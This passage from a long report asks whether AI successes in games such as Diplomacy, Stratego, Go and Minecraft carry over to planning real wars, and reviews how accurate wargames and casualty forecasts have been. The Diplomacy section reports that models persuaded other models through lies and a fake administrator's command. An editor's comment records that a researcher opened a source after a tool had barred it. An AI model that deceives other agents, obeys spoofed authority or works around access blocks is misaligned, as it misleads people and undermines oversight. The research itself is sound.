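Here Q(a) is the expected result of a set of orders a, given what the other players are likely to do. The second sum measures how far π departs from human play, and λ sets the penalty for departing. Under the best policy, π(a) is proportional to τ(a) · e^(Q(a)/λ).

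Suppose Germany can either keep the peace on its border with France or launch a surprise attack. People in this position keep the peace 95% of the time and attack 5% of the time. Peace would bring Germany an expected 30% of the final score, and an attack would bring 40%. With λ at 1, the program attacks 5.5% of the time, almost the same rate as people. With λ at 0.1 it attacks 12.5% of the time, and with λ at 0.01 it attacks 99.9% of the time. The program uses the same formula with a larger λ to predict what the other players will do, assuming that they mostly act like people but avoid terrible mistakes.

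A program called Diplodocus combined this rule with self-play. Two versions of the program ranked first and third in a 200-game tournament that included 62 people and allowed no talking. AI had therefore learned to handle seven players, secret orders and an enormous choice of moves, but only with the help of records of human play.

### Cicero

In 2022 Meta added conversation. Its program Cicero learned from tens of thousands of online games with messages. On each turn, it used the board and the conversation so far to predict everyone's orders, then planned its own with the anchored method. A language model with 2.7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) wrote messages to fit those plans, such as a request for support in an attack Cicero intended to make. Other programs removed messages that made no sense or revealed too much. When other players replied, Cicero updated its predictions and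 sometimes its plans.

Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people, who didn't know that one of the players was a machine. Its average score was 25.8%, more than twice the human average of 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of players who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. These results show that Cicero played well, but not that it was better than the best humans.

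*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) found that messages did little to help Cicero gain supply centres against copies of itself, although many people had concluded that AI had mastered negotiation. In 180 games of Diplomacy, only three of the seven copies could communicate. Those three wrote freely in 60 games, could send only messages about moves in another 60, and sent random messages from old games in the rest. Messages about moves helped most, bringing an estimated 0.2 more supply centres than random messages, compared with 2.8 more for playing France instead of Russia.

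The estimate for messages is uncertain (−0.5 to 0.9), so they may still have a modest benefit. Copies of Cicero also already predict one another well, so conversation can add less than it would among strangers. Wongkamjan and colleagues therefore also organised two dozen games with people. Before negotiating, each person wrote down the orders they planned to give. If they then changed those orders toward what another player had asked for, that counted as persuasion. Players also marked messages they thought were lies.

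Cicero won nearly all of these games, some of them against top players. But people could reliably tell it was a machine, and it was less persuasive and less deceptive than they were. It mostly proposed deals that suited its plans and did little to build alliances, something the best human players do well. Its victories are good evidence that AI can plan among seven players who talk to each other, but much weaker evidence that it can win people over, which matters more in politics than tactical skill.

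### Language models at the same board

Cicero needed a great deal of specialised training to play Diplomacy. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had ordinary language models play the full game, including negotiation, without special training for it. A program described the board in words and listed every legal order and the nearby enemies. For comparison, each model played France in 20 games against six copies of a small model, Devstral-Small.

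Larger models generally did better, and the scores correlated fairly well (0.65) with the models' ratings as chatbots, which suggests that general ability helps. But between 6% and 14% of the models' orders were invalid, even though they were shown the legal ones. Smaller models also tended to leave their units in place. Mistral-Small ordered its units to hold their positions 58.9% of the time until Duffy and colleagues wrote more aggressive instructions, which cut this to 24.1%. With those instructions, Devstral-Small won nine out of ten games as France, up from three.

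Negotiation sometimes seemed to hurt a model's play. OpenAI's o3 and the Chinese model Kimi-K2, the two best players, scored about the same when everyone could talk, but o3 was clearly ahead when nobody could. Duffy and colleagues suspect that o3's good relations with other players had made it less likely to take their territory.

They also tested persuasion directly by setting up a position in which every other player regarded Turkey as an enemy. A model playing Turkey then had one round of messages to change their minds. Lies and sincere apologies worked much better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. A command from a fake administrator worked about as often as the best honest or dishonest argument, and moved opinions more than twice as far. All the targets were copies of Mistral-Small, so these results may reflect that model's gullibility more than how persuasion works in general.

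The study used models released in 2025 or earlier and didn't test them against human experts, so it can't show how well the much stronger models of late 2026 would do. It does show that a system can play a legal and sometimes sensible game of Diplomacy without having practised in a Diplomacy simulator. But the study still used a simulator to work out the result of every order, reject illegal orders, and let the researchers replay a single turn up to 120 times to see what a different message would have achieved.

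### What every system kept

AI has handled hidden information best, reaching superhuman play in both poker and Stratego. It has done next best with real-time play and very large numbers of possible actions, though it relied on human games in StarCraft and a restricted set of heroes in Dota. Results in games with many players depend on whether the players can form alliances. Pluribus learned multiplayer poker without human games, while Diplomacy programs needed them to play well with people. AI remains weakest at negotiation, since Cicero seems to have won at Diplomacy mainly through tactics.

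Every system still had an exact simulator, fixed rules and a defined score. Some used the simulator to make up for missing conditions. A poker program can calculate its regret because the simulator can show what another action would have earned. A network can learn to guess hidden Stratego pieces because the computer stores each piece's identity. Governments rarely get such corrections quickly. American officials learned only in the early 1990s that the Soviet force in Cuba in 1962 had possessed nuclear warheads for short-range weapons.

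These systems refute the broad objection that AI can only win at games like chess, but they leave the narrower objection about simulators, rules and rewards largely unanswered. Hiding the rules from the player does little to answer it either. Luo and colleagues describe ARC-AGI-3, a test in which recent language models face unfamiliar games without instructions and have to work out both the rules and the goal. The model doesn't know the rules, but they stay fixed, and a program still keeps score. MuZero also learned to predict games whose rules never changed.

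Ars Technica raised the same objection about Ataraxos, noting that negotiations, markets and military conflicts usually lack fixed rules and clear winners. According to MIT News' *With most information hidden, the game Stratego had stumped AI—until now*, the developers reply that the gap is smaller than it looks, because work on any real problem begins with a simplified model of it. Planners do build such models, but practice in a simplified model is the same as real play only if the model is right. Ataraxos avoided this problem because its simulator was the game itself.

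| System | Hidden information | More than two sides | Enormous choice of moves | No turns | Negotiation | Exact simulator, fixed rules and defined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libratus (poker) | Yes | No | Partly | No | No | Kept |
| Pluribus (poker) | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | Kept |
| AlphaStar (StarCraft II) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Kept |
| OpenAI Five (Dota 2) | Yes | No, two teams | Yes | Yes | No | Kept |
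| Generals.io program | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Kept |
| DeepNash (Stratego) | Yes | No | No | No | No | Kept |
| Ataraxos (Stratego) | Yes | No | No | No | No | Kept |
| Diplodocus (Diplomacy) | Secret orders only | Yes | Yes | Simultaneous orders | No | Kept |
| Cicero (Diplomacy) | Secret orders and private messages | Yes | Yes | Simultaneous orders | Yes | Kept |
| Language models (Diplomacy) | Secret orders and private messages | Yes | Yes | Simultaneous orders | Yes | Kept, but not used for practice |

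<!-- Note for the editor: page S6 (Sokota and colleagues) is not used. The researcher opened it after a tool barred the Nature copy and said not to seek it elsewhere, and asked you to confirm that it may be used; no confirmation was attached. The section therefore gives no dollar cost for Ataraxos and little detail on its simulator or hidden-piece model. The 163 million figure and the Ars Technica attribution come from your brief. No 2026 study of Diplomacy was among the pages. -->

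## Can a learned model of the world replace an exact simulator?

AlphaZero depended on exact rules both to simulate its training games and, during every game, to work out where each line of moves would lead. A system planning a war would have no such rules, so it would have to learn to predict the results of its actions. In 2019 DeepMind replaced the rules in AlphaZero's search with a learned world model. The new program, MuZero, played Go as well as AlphaZero, although it still learned from games played under the exact rules.

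### How MuZero plans without the rules

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) replaced the rules in AlphaZero's search with three functions trained together.

The *representation function*, h, converts the program's input into a hidden state, a large array of numbers. The input is the last eight board positions in Go and the last 32 screen images in Atari video games.

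s⁰ = h(recent observations)

The *dynamics function*, g, takes a hidden state and a possible action, a, and predicts the immediate reward, r, and the next hidden state. The index k is the number of imagined steps from the present.

rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

The *prediction function*, f, takes a hidden state and produces a list of move probabilities p and a value v, the same two outputs as AlphaZero's network.

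pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

Suppose MuZero is considering move A and the reply B. It calculates s¹ from s⁰ and A, then s² from s¹ and B, and gets the value of the resulting position from f(s²). It never works out what the board would look like. Otherwise, its search is almost the same as AlphaZero's. MuZero runs 800 trials per move in board games and 50 in Atari.

Training compares these predictions with what happened in real games. The program picks a moment t from a stored game, feeds the next five actual moves through g one after another, and adjusts its weights θ to reduce

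l = Σₖ [lʳ(uₜ₊ₖ, rᵏ) + lᵛ(zₜ₊ₖ, vᵏ) + lᵖ(πₜ₊ₖ, pᵏ)] + c‖θ‖²

where k runs from 0 to 5. The terms in brackets measure how far the predicted reward, value and move probabilities are from the actual reward u, the eventual result z and the search probabilities π. Board games give no reward until the end, so Schrittwieser and colleagues left out the first term for them. If k stopped at 0, the rest would be AlphaGo Zero's loss. The later steps make the program learn the rules, or something that works as well. If the third move captures a large group of stones, v³ will probably be wrong unless the hidden state has changed to reflect the capture.

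MuZero's designers still gave it some help. They supplied the list of legal moves for the current position, but not for later positions in its search. In chess, they gave it the last 100 positions as input instead of eight, because a draw can depend on moves made long before.

### Playing as well as AlphaZero

MuZero, using a learned model, matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and ended up slightly stronger at Go. Schrittwieser and colleagues then tested the trained Go programs with longer searches. MuZero had trained with searches of about a tenth of a second, but with searches of up to ten seconds it still played as well as AlphaZero did with the true rules and the same amount of time. If small errors in the model had been accumulating, the longer searches should have revealed them.

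Longer searches helped much less in Atari games. Scores rose slightly up to about 100 trials per move, levelled off, and then fell a little. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect that the model was less accurate there than in Go. Some events on an Atari screen also can't be predicted from recent images. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, the ghosts become edible for a while, and the last few frames don't show when this will end.

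MuZero set a record across 57 Atari games. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester scores 100%, its median score was 2,041%. But it scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, a maze game in which a player has to do many things right before earning any points.

This result is weaker evidence against the need for simulators than it first appears, because MuZero had unlimited access to the real games while it was learning. For each board game, 1,000 of Google's TPU chips generated games while 16 trained the network. Each Atari game took 20 billion frames of play, or more than ten years at normal speed. A version that learned from 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play, still reached a median score of 731%.

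All this play also corrected the model. If the model wrongly predicted that a move would win, the search would select it, MuZero would play it and lose, and the lost game would become training data. MuZero could therefore start with a bad model, whereas a military planner would have to lose real battles to improve one in the same way.

### What MuZero's model gets wrong

In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues tested how reliable MuZero's model was away from familiar play. They trained dozens of copies of MuZero on three simple games: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft (Lunar Lander), and breaking bricks with a bouncing ball (Breakout). They started the model and the real game from the same situation, applied the same series of actions to both, and compared the reward the model predicted with the reward the game gave.

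MuZero's predictions a step or two ahead were almost perfect when the actions were ones it would choose itself, but errors grew over five or ten steps. Jinke He and colleagues then tried every possible sequence of four actions in Lunar Lander and Breakout, and of eight in the pole game, and ranked the sequences by how likely MuZero was to choose them. The less likely a sequence was, the worse the model predicted its reward. This makes sense because the model learned from MuZero's own games, which contained few examples of actions MuZero avoids.

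The same problem affects improvement over time. In Lunar Lander and the pole game, models saved early in training made large errors when used to evaluate policies that the same program learned later. Searching a model for longer won't find a better policy if the model doesn't predict better results for it.

Finally, He and colleagues ran the search without MuZero's move probabilities to guide it. This worked somewhat in the pole game, though much less well than an unguided search of the real game, and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the usual guidance, searching the model improved on MuZero's first choice of action in Lunar Lander and the pole game, but only modestly compared with searching the real game. The guidance seems to keep the search among actions whose results the model can predict.

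Some of the problems with unguided search don't come from the model. In an earlier DeepMind study, *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues had MuZero consider moves without regard to their probabilities, and its performance collapsed even when it searched with the real simulator. The value function was unreliable in positions that MuZero rarely reached, so the search misjudged those positions even with exact rules. He and colleagues avoided this by estimating a position's value from random play in the model instead of using the value function. Even so, in Breakout, removing the guidance hurt a search of the real game as much as a search of the model, so model error can't be the whole explanation there.

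Hamrick and colleagues also measured when search matters most. They tested eight tasks, including Go on a small board, and set the full program's median score at 100%. A version that looked only one step ahead during training and didn't search at all in the test reached 47%. A version that searched normally during training but not in the test reached 90%. Most of the model's benefit therefore came from using it to train the policy. A government might also gain more from officers who had trained with a good model of war than from consulting the model during a crisis.

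### How small errors add up

A mathematical result called the simulation lemma, due to Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh, limits how badly a slightly wrong model can mislead. Suppose an episode lasts H steps and each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, which the model gets right. Suppose also that in every situation, and for every action, the model's probabilities for what comes next are wrong by at most ε, meaning that moving a share ε of the probability from some outcomes to others would make them correct. Then for any policy,

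|V − V̂| ≤ ε · H(H − 1)/2

where V is the true average total reward and V̂ is the model's prediction of it.

The proof starts with the model and the world in the same situation. Each step adds at most ε to the difference between the situations the model predicts and those that actually arise, so after t steps the difference is at most tε. The predicted average reward at that step is therefore also wrong by at most tε. Adding these errors over all H steps, 0 + ε + 2ε + … + (H − 1)ε, gives the result.

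The lemma's limit on the error grows with the square of the number of steps. If ε is 0.01, the predicted total over 10 steps is within 0.45 of the true total, which is accurate for a maximum of 10. Over 50 steps, the prediction can be off by 12.25 out of 50. Over 200 steps, it can be off by 199 out of 200, so the lemma guarantees almost nothing.

If a model predicts each step correctly with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, it predicts all n steps of a forecast correctly with probability pⁿ.

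| Accuracy per step | All of 50 steps right | All of 500 steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 95% | 61% |
| 99.99% | 99.5% | 95% |

Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, use this formula to explain why language models go wrong in long tasks. The formula can be too pessimistic, since many mistakes don't matter. For example, getting the weather wrong may not affect a battle forecast if nobody fights that day. Because of this, MuZero can predict only rewards, values and good moves, and ignore everything else on the screen. But the formula can also be too optimistic, because mistakes are rarely independent. Once a model has predicted something impossible, its next prediction starts from a situation unlike any in its training data.

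The lemma also assumes that the model is accurate for every action in every situation. The Dutch experiments suggest that a learned model is accurate mainly for what its training data contain. A model that was 99% accurate on average for past wars could be less accurate for a strategy nobody had tried.

### Why planning makes model error worse

A planner compares many plans and picks the one with the best predicted result. A plan can score highest because it is good or because the model overestimates its result. The more plans the planner compares, the more likely it is to find one whose result the model badly overestimates.

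Suppose every available plan has a 50% chance of success. The model's estimates are right on average, but each has a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If the planner compares ten plans, the one that looks best will have an estimated chance of about 65% on average. That estimate rises to 75% with 100 plans and 82% with 1,000, but the real chance is still 50%. With an exact simulator, comparing more plans can only help.

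Hamrick and colleagues saw signs of this. When they gave trained programs up to 625 trials per move, many more than in training, the median score fell 4.7 percentage points below normal. In a simplified Pac-Man with unfamiliar mazes, scores rose slightly up to 125 trials and then dropped sharply. Scores also dropped with the real simulator, because the value function has errors too, but only at 3,125 trials.

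One remedy is to replan constantly. A program can use its model to choose an action, take it, observe the result, and plan again from there. MuZero does this at every move, so a wrong prediction about the tenth move ahead does no harm if the program corrects it in time. Replanning works poorly when the first action can't be undone. For example, Kennedy could have changed his plans after an air strike on Cuba, but he couldn't have undone the strike.

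Another remedy is to simulate only a few steps with the learned model and use a value function to estimate the rest. Hamrick and colleagues found that looking just two moves ahead during training produced a reasonable policy even for small-board Go. But this approach still needs a value function, and MuZero learned its own from the results of complete games.

A planner can also stay close to behaviour that the model has seen. MuZero's move probabilities have this effect, and the Diplomacy programs' penalty for departing from human play has a similar one. Staying close to known behaviour makes predictions more reliable but rules out the most original strategies. AlphaGo Zero became superhuman by abandoning human habits, which was safe because the simulator scored strange moves as accurately as ordinary ones. A general who relied on a model learned from past wars would have to choose between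 plans whose results the model could predict and plans that would surprise the enemy.

### Learning Minecraft from recordings

The Dreamer programs go further than MuZero, because their policies learn entirely from imagined experience. DreamerV3 plays a game for a while, updates its world model from what happened, and then improves its policy inside the model. It was the first program to learn to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human examples. Minecraft players explore a world made of blocks, and to get a diamond they have to gather wood, stone and iron and make a series of better tools. DreamerV3 needed about 1,400 hours, or 58 days, of play in the real game.

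Its successor, Dreamer 4, didn't play the real game during training. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap trained it on 2,541 hours of recordings that OpenAI had collected by paying people to play Minecraft (*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, 2025). The recordings included the players' screens, mouse movements and key presses.

A neural network first learned to predict the next image from earlier images and actions. It then learned to imitate the players and to predict when they would complete a task, such as making a pickaxe. Finally, the program practised inside its own predictions. Starting from a moment in the recordings, it chose actions, generated the images that would follow, and estimated the reward. Training made an action more likely if it turned out better than the value function had predicted, and less likely if it turned out worse. A penalty kept the policy close to what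 it had learned from the human players.

Hafner and colleagues then tested the program in the real game, in 1,000 new worlds for an hour each. The table compares it with a version that had learned to imitate people but hadn't practised in the model.

| Milestone | Imitation only | With practice in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Log | 99.6% | 99.1% |
| Planks | 99.6% | 98.9% |
| Crafting table | 99.1% | 98.5% |
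| Stick | 98.9% | 98.7% |
| Wooden pickaxe | 97.3% | 96.6% |
| Cobblestone | 97.2% | 95.9% |
| Stone pickaxe | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| Iron ore | 62.9% | 66.7% |
| Furnace | 51.1% | 58.1% |
| Iron ingot | 27.8% | 39.5% |
| Iron pickaxe | 16.9% | 29.0% |
| Diamond | 0% | 0.7% |

Practice in the learned model made no difference to Dreamer 4's success on the easy steps, but it nearly doubled the success rate for iron pickaxes and led to diamonds in seven of 1,000 games. Experienced human players take 20 minutes on average to find a diamond. Dreamer 4 is therefore far from superhuman at this task, even though Hafner and colleagues gave it a fixed list of subtasks in the right order.

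Dreamer 4's success still weakens the objection. A person needs about 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions to reach a diamond, and a model that was 99% accurate per action would have essentially no chance of predicting the results of all of them correctly. Dreamer 4 didn't need to predict the whole sequence, because it practised on limited stretches of imagined play. In the real game, it saw the actual screen before each action, so its mistakes about the future didn't accumulate.

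Human players attempted 16 tasks inside the model, such as building a wall or riding a boat, and completed 14, compared with five in the best earlier model of Minecraft. But the newer model's memory covers only the last 9.6 seconds, and objects in the player's inventory sometimes turn into other objects.

Dreamer 4 can also learn from video that doesn't show what the players pressed. When Hafner and colleagues supplied mouse and keyboard data for only 100 of the 2,541 hours of video, the model predicted the effects of actions almost as well as with all of it. In another test, they supplied this data only for Minecraft's ordinary landscapes. The model still predicted the effects of actions fairly well in the game's two other regions, a lava-filled underworld and a place of yellow blocks and black towers, for which it had only video. This matters for conflict because much of the available evidence,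 such as public footage of battles, doesn't include the orders behind the action, which may be secret.

Recordings can also bias a world model. In half of the sequences used in Dreamer 4's later training, a player completed a task. Hafner and colleagues didn't train the world model on these sequences, because it would have predicted success too often.

Minecraft was still a much easier setting than a war, because its rules were the same in the recordings and in the test, thousands of hours of similar play were available, and nothing in the game was trying to mislead the program.

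### Language models as simulators

A language model can act as a simulator by predicting the results of actions as text. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) trained two language models to imitate seven kinds of computer environment, including web search, phone apps and the command line. When given a command, the models predict the text the computer would print. The training data included more than ten million recorded interactions with real systems.

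Other AI systems can then practise in the simulated environment. The Qwen Team reports that they improve more this way than by practising in real environments alone. One reason is that users can request rare problems, such as a disk that fills up halfway through an installation. Military trainers might want this too, since armies must prepare for rare emergencies. But computer environments are cheap to run and easy to reset, so Qwen could collect millions of true outcomes to learn from.

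*Qwen-AgentWorld* also cites a 2025 proof by Richens and colleagues that any agent able to handle a sufficiently broad range of tasks must have learned a world model. If so, a general-purpose AI already has a model it could plan with and doesn't need a separate simulator for that. The proof doesn't imply that this model would be accurate about subjects where the AI had little experience.

*World Agent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) tested how well eight language models could predict artificial worlds. A conventional program ran each world by fixed rules, so every prediction had a definite right answer. The models had to predict which facts would change and what their new values would be. Scores could range from 0 to 1, with deductions for missed changes and for predicted changes that didn't happen.

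Some tests gave the models explicit rules, and others gave only a rough description of how the world worked. With explicit rules but no updates on what had actually happened, the average score fell from 0.68 for the first part of an episode to 0.44 for the last. With the rough description, it fell from 0.27 to 0.04. The models were better at predicting which processes would occur than the resulting numbers. A planner with similar weaknesses might foresee that a blockade would cause shortages but not how severe they would be.

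Regular feedback made a large difference. When models had only the rough description but learned the true state after each action, their scores fell only from 0.43 to 0.39, which supports constant replanning. However, when Chen and colleagues asked for the state 48 time units ahead, scores averaged only about 0.15, so feedback helped models keep up with events more than it helped them predict far ahead. Most of the eight models were small, inexpensive versions, and the strongest systems of late 2026 might do considerably better.

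### Turning rules into programs

A language model can also write a simulator as ordinary code. A program has an advantage over a neural network because a correctly written rule stays correct however many times the program applies it. People can also read the code and find its mistakes.

Alaswad and colleagues invented a game called FLUX, whose rules existed only as a written description, and converted that description into a working simulator. Programs that learned by playing in the simulator won about 79% of their games. Language models that played from the text won about 11%, and they made illegal moves and lost track of the state of the game. The description of FLUX contained everything needed to build an exact simulator, so the programs could practise under the same favourable conditions as AlphaZero.

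Most real situations don't come with complete rules, so a program has to infer them. In *Mind-Studio* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a small simulator of an Atari game after studying recorded play. The model also receives a file describing the game's objects, controls and layout, including where the walls are. The simulator's predictions count as correct only if they put the player's character in exactly the right place a fraction of a second later.

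In Montezuma's Revenge, where MuZero had scored nothing, 48.7% of a learned model's predictions for chosen actions were correct, compared with 0.3% for an earlier method. A language model that planned with these predictions reached five of the eight goals set by Dong and colleagues, though it could return to its last successful point when it got stuck. The earlier method did better in one test on another game, Alien. A model that is wrong about half the time over a fraction of a second can still help a planner that checks the real game after every step, but it couldn't support a plan for a whole campaign.

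These methods could help with the parts of a conflict that follow known rules, such as how much fuel a convoy needs. They help less with an enemy government's decisions, because there is no rule book for them and no large collection of similar recordings.

### Opponents who adapt to predictions

A model that accurately describes a human opponent's past play can become wrong once a program acts on it, because the opponent, unlike a block of iron ore in Minecraft, may adapt. Suppose someone plays rock in 60% of games of rock paper scissors, and paper and scissors in 20% each. A program using a model trained on these games would always play paper, which would win 60% of the time and lose 20%. Once the opponent noticed, they could switch to scissors and win every game.

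In Go, MuZero doesn't have to predict which move its opponent will make. Its search looks for the opponent's best replies in the same way as it looks for its own best moves, so the model only has to predict what each move would lead to. Assuming the strongest reply is sensible when one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, but it would have been a poor guide in the Cuban missile crisis. Kennedy needed to know what Khrushchev would actually do. If he had assumed that Khrushchev would always choose the reply that hurt the United States most, he would have expected a nuclear attack whatever he did, and would have had no reason to prefer a blockade to an air strike.

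On 19 September 1962, American intelligence agencies judged it unlikely that the Soviet Union would base nuclear missiles in Cuba, partly because doing so would break with past Soviet practice. Less than a month later, a spy plane photographed the missile sites. Khrushchev had kept the operation secret so that the Americans would go on expecting his usual behaviour until the missiles were ready.

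None of the experiments with MuZero, Dreamer or language models tested a learned model against people who were trying to make its predictions fail. The nearest evidence comes from He and colleagues, who found that a model made large errors about policies its own program learned later. An opponent who changes strategy creates a similar difficulty, because the model's data come from the old strategy. The Diplomacy program Cicero predicted human players well enough to beat most of them, but they didn't know one of their opponents was a machine, so they had little reason to adapt to it.

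The poker program Libratus and the Stratego program Ataraxos faced people who were looking for weaknesses, and withstood them mainly by playing close to an equilibrium. But both programs had found their strategies in exact simulators. A program could instead look for an equilibrium inside a learned model. If the model's estimate of the chance of winning were within δ of the truth for every pair of strategies, the resulting policy would guarantee a chance of winning within 2δ of the best that any policy could guarantee in the real conflict.

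With 99% accuracy per step, δ could be as high as 40 percentage points after 50 steps, which would make the guarantee worthless. The condition also has to hold for every strategy the opponent might use. Learned models are least accurate about unfamiliar strategies, which an opponent looking for a weakness has good reason to try.

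## How well have wargames and combat simulations predicted real wars?

Armies have simulated war since at least the 1820s, when Prussian officers began training with a table-top game. An AI that practised war would probably start with the simulators armed forces already use, so their past accuracy matters.

A *wargame* is an exercise in which people make the decisions of opposing sides in a staged conflict. Deciding what happens as a result of the players' orders is called *adjudication*. Umpires may use their own judgement, roll dice and look up the result in a table, or run a computer program. A *combat simulation* is a mathematical or computer model that calculates losses and movement in battle. It needs no players and can run thousands of times. Many wargames use combat simulations for adjudication.

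Some of these calculations are very simple. *Forecasting Approaches in Operations Desert Shield and Desert Storm* (Anderson, 2020) reproduces a table from a 1987 US Army manual that lists daily losses by type of operation. In the table, a division attacking a fortified zone loses 6.3% of its strength in battle on the first day and 3.2% on each later day. A division of 15,000 people would therefore lose 945 on the first day and about 450 on the second. The percentages came mainly from the First World War and the Korean War.

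### Lanchester's square law

More elaborate simulations often calculate losses with equations that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published in 1916. Suppose R red soldiers fight G green ones, and everyone can aim at any enemy. Each green soldier disables g red soldiers per day, and each red soldier disables r green ones, so

dR/dt = −gG and dG/dt = −rR

Dividing the second equation by the first gives dG/dR = rR/(gG), or gG dG = rR dR. Integrating both sides shows that one quantity stays the same throughout the battle:

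rR² − gG² = constant

An army's fighting strength is therefore its effectiveness multiplied by the *square* of its numbers. *Lanchester combat models* (MacKay, 2005) gives the example of a red army with twice as many units as a green army whose units are three times as effective. If Red has 1,000 soldiers with effectiveness r = 0.01 and Green has 500 with g = 0.03, Red's strength is 0.01 × 1,000² = 10,000 and Green's is 0.03 × 500² = 7,500. The difference of 2,500 never changes, so when Green has no soldiers left, 0.01R² = 2,500 and Red still has 500.

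Green could win by fighting the two halves of the red army separately, which is the mathematical case for concentrating one's forces. Against the first 500 red soldiers, Green has a strength of 7,500 to Red's 2,500, and 408 green soldiers survive. Those 408 then beat the second half, and 289 survive.

Lanchester also proposed a *linear law* for armies that fire into an area without aiming at individuals. Losses then depend on the number of targets as well as the number of shooters, and rR − gG stays constant. With the same armies, Green now wins with 167 soldiers left. A third version, the *logarithmic law*, makes each side's losses depend only on its own numbers. A simulation that uses the wrong law can therefore predict the wrong winner, even if every number put into it is right.

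### Testing the laws on real battles

Few real battles have good enough records to show which Lanchester law to use. Bracken (1995), in *Lanchester models of the ardennes campaign*, notes that day-by-day data for both sides are very rare. Researchers have mostly used three Second World War battles: Iwo Jima, Kursk and the Ardennes. They measure fit with R², which is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a model no better than guessing the average every day.

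Lanchester's square law fits the battle of Iwo Jima very well, but the battle hardly distinguishes it from the linear and logarithmic laws. Stymfal (2022), in *Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law*, repeated Engel's 1954 analysis and got an R² of 0.994 for the square law, compared with 0.941 for the logarithmic law and 0.903 for the linear law. Stymfal could test the equations only against American troop numbers, because the daily Japanese numbers came from the model itself. Japanese effectiveness, which the square law assumes is constant, varied a lot from day to day and tended to fall.

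The laws do much worse on Kursk and the Ardennes, which have records for both sides. *Putting the art before the force* (Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce, 2010) collects the results of earlier studies, which appear below beside Stymfal's.

| Battle and data | Square law | Linear law | Logarithmic law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iwo Jima, American troops | 0.994 | 0.903 | 0.941 |
| Kursk, soldiers fighting each day | 0.289 | 0.622 | 0.535 |
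| Kursk, soldiers and weapons combined | about 0.1 | about 0.1 | about 0.1 |
| Ardennes, soldiers and weapons combined | about 0.3 | about 0.3 | about 0.3 |

*Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (Lucas and Turkes, 2004), the source of the last two rows, concluded that none of the three laws fits well or consistently beats the others. When another study divided Kursk into four phases, such as the German attack on prepared defences and the later withdrawal, R² rose to about 0.8 for every law. Using the average losses in each phase did equally well, so Lanchester's equations added almost nothing to knowing what kind of fighting was going on.

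Pincombe and colleagues found one reason for the poor fit. In the equations, more soldiers fire more shots, but on most days at Kursk the Germans' use of small-arms ammunition was unrelated to how many of their soldiers were fighting. Johnson and MacKay (2011), in *Lanchester models and the battle of Britain*, found a different oddity: both air forces' losses depended mainly on how many sorties the Germans flew.

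Researchers keep modifying Lanchester's equations. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model*, report that their version fits Kursk and Iwo Jima markedly better than the square law. But a model fitted after a battle can use that battle's data to estimate each side's effectiveness, and a forecaster doesn't have those data.

### The forecasts for the 1991 Gulf War

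After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, American officials and analysts spent the next five months estimating how many casualties there would be in a war to drive the Iraqis out. Few wars have had so many public forecasts. The table uses figures from the Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the 1990-1991 Gulf War Forecasts* (2016) and two companion articles.

| Forecaster | US killed | US killed and wounded |
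|---|---|---|
| Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Security Council, as reported in September 1990 | – | 20,000–30,000 |
| Military medical staff, December 1990 | 7,000 | 20,000 |
| Joshua Epstein, using a combat model | 1,049–4,136 | 3,000–16,000 |
| Barry Posen, using past wars | 1,000 in the better case | 4,000–10,000 |
| Trevor Dupuy, using a combat model, for plans with a ground attack | 564–2,068 | 2,422–11,290 |
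| John Mearsheimer, using no model | under 1,000 | – |
| Actual result | 148 | 615 |

As late as February 1991, the Army's personnel command expected 20,000 American casualties in the first five days of ground combat. The ground war lasted about four days, and the whole war caused about a thirtieth as many American casualties.

Dupuy, a retired colonel, had spent decades collecting data on past battles. The Dupuy Institute's *Forecasting the 1990-1991 Gulf War* (2016) lists his estimates for five plans, with a stated margin of error of 50%. Even with that margin, the lowest estimate for a plan with a ground attack was 1,451, more than twice the true figure. Anderson gives Dupuy's forecast as 3,337 and rightly considers it far better than the Army's, but it was still more than five times the true figure.

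Dupuy did much better on the length of the war. He expected up to 42 days, and it lasted about that long, though he had allowed 10 to 14 days for the ground fighting. According to the Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the TNDA 1990-91 Gulf War Forecast* (2016), he later said he had underestimated the bombing, the surprise, and the superiority of the American and allied troops. He had also used inaccurate troop numbers, assuming that 480,000 Iraqis would face 435,000 opponents. Only 200,000 to 220,000 Iraqis remained in and near Kuwait when about 540,000 opponents attacked.

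Epstein blamed his inputs too. He told the Seattle Times (*Prophets And Losses*, 1991) that the Iraqis hadn't resisted, and added, "If war doesn't happen, the model doesn't apply." But whether the enemy will fight is one of the main things a commander needs to know beforehand.

The official forecasts may have been wrong partly because people acted on them. The earliest estimates probably assumed a frontal attack by a smaller force. Worry about casualties helped persuade George H. W. Bush's administration to send more troops and go around the Iraqi defences. A forecast that leads to a better plan is useful even if it turns out wrong. But this doesn't excuse the estimates of 20,000 that officials were still making after the plan had changed.

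### Biddle's explanation

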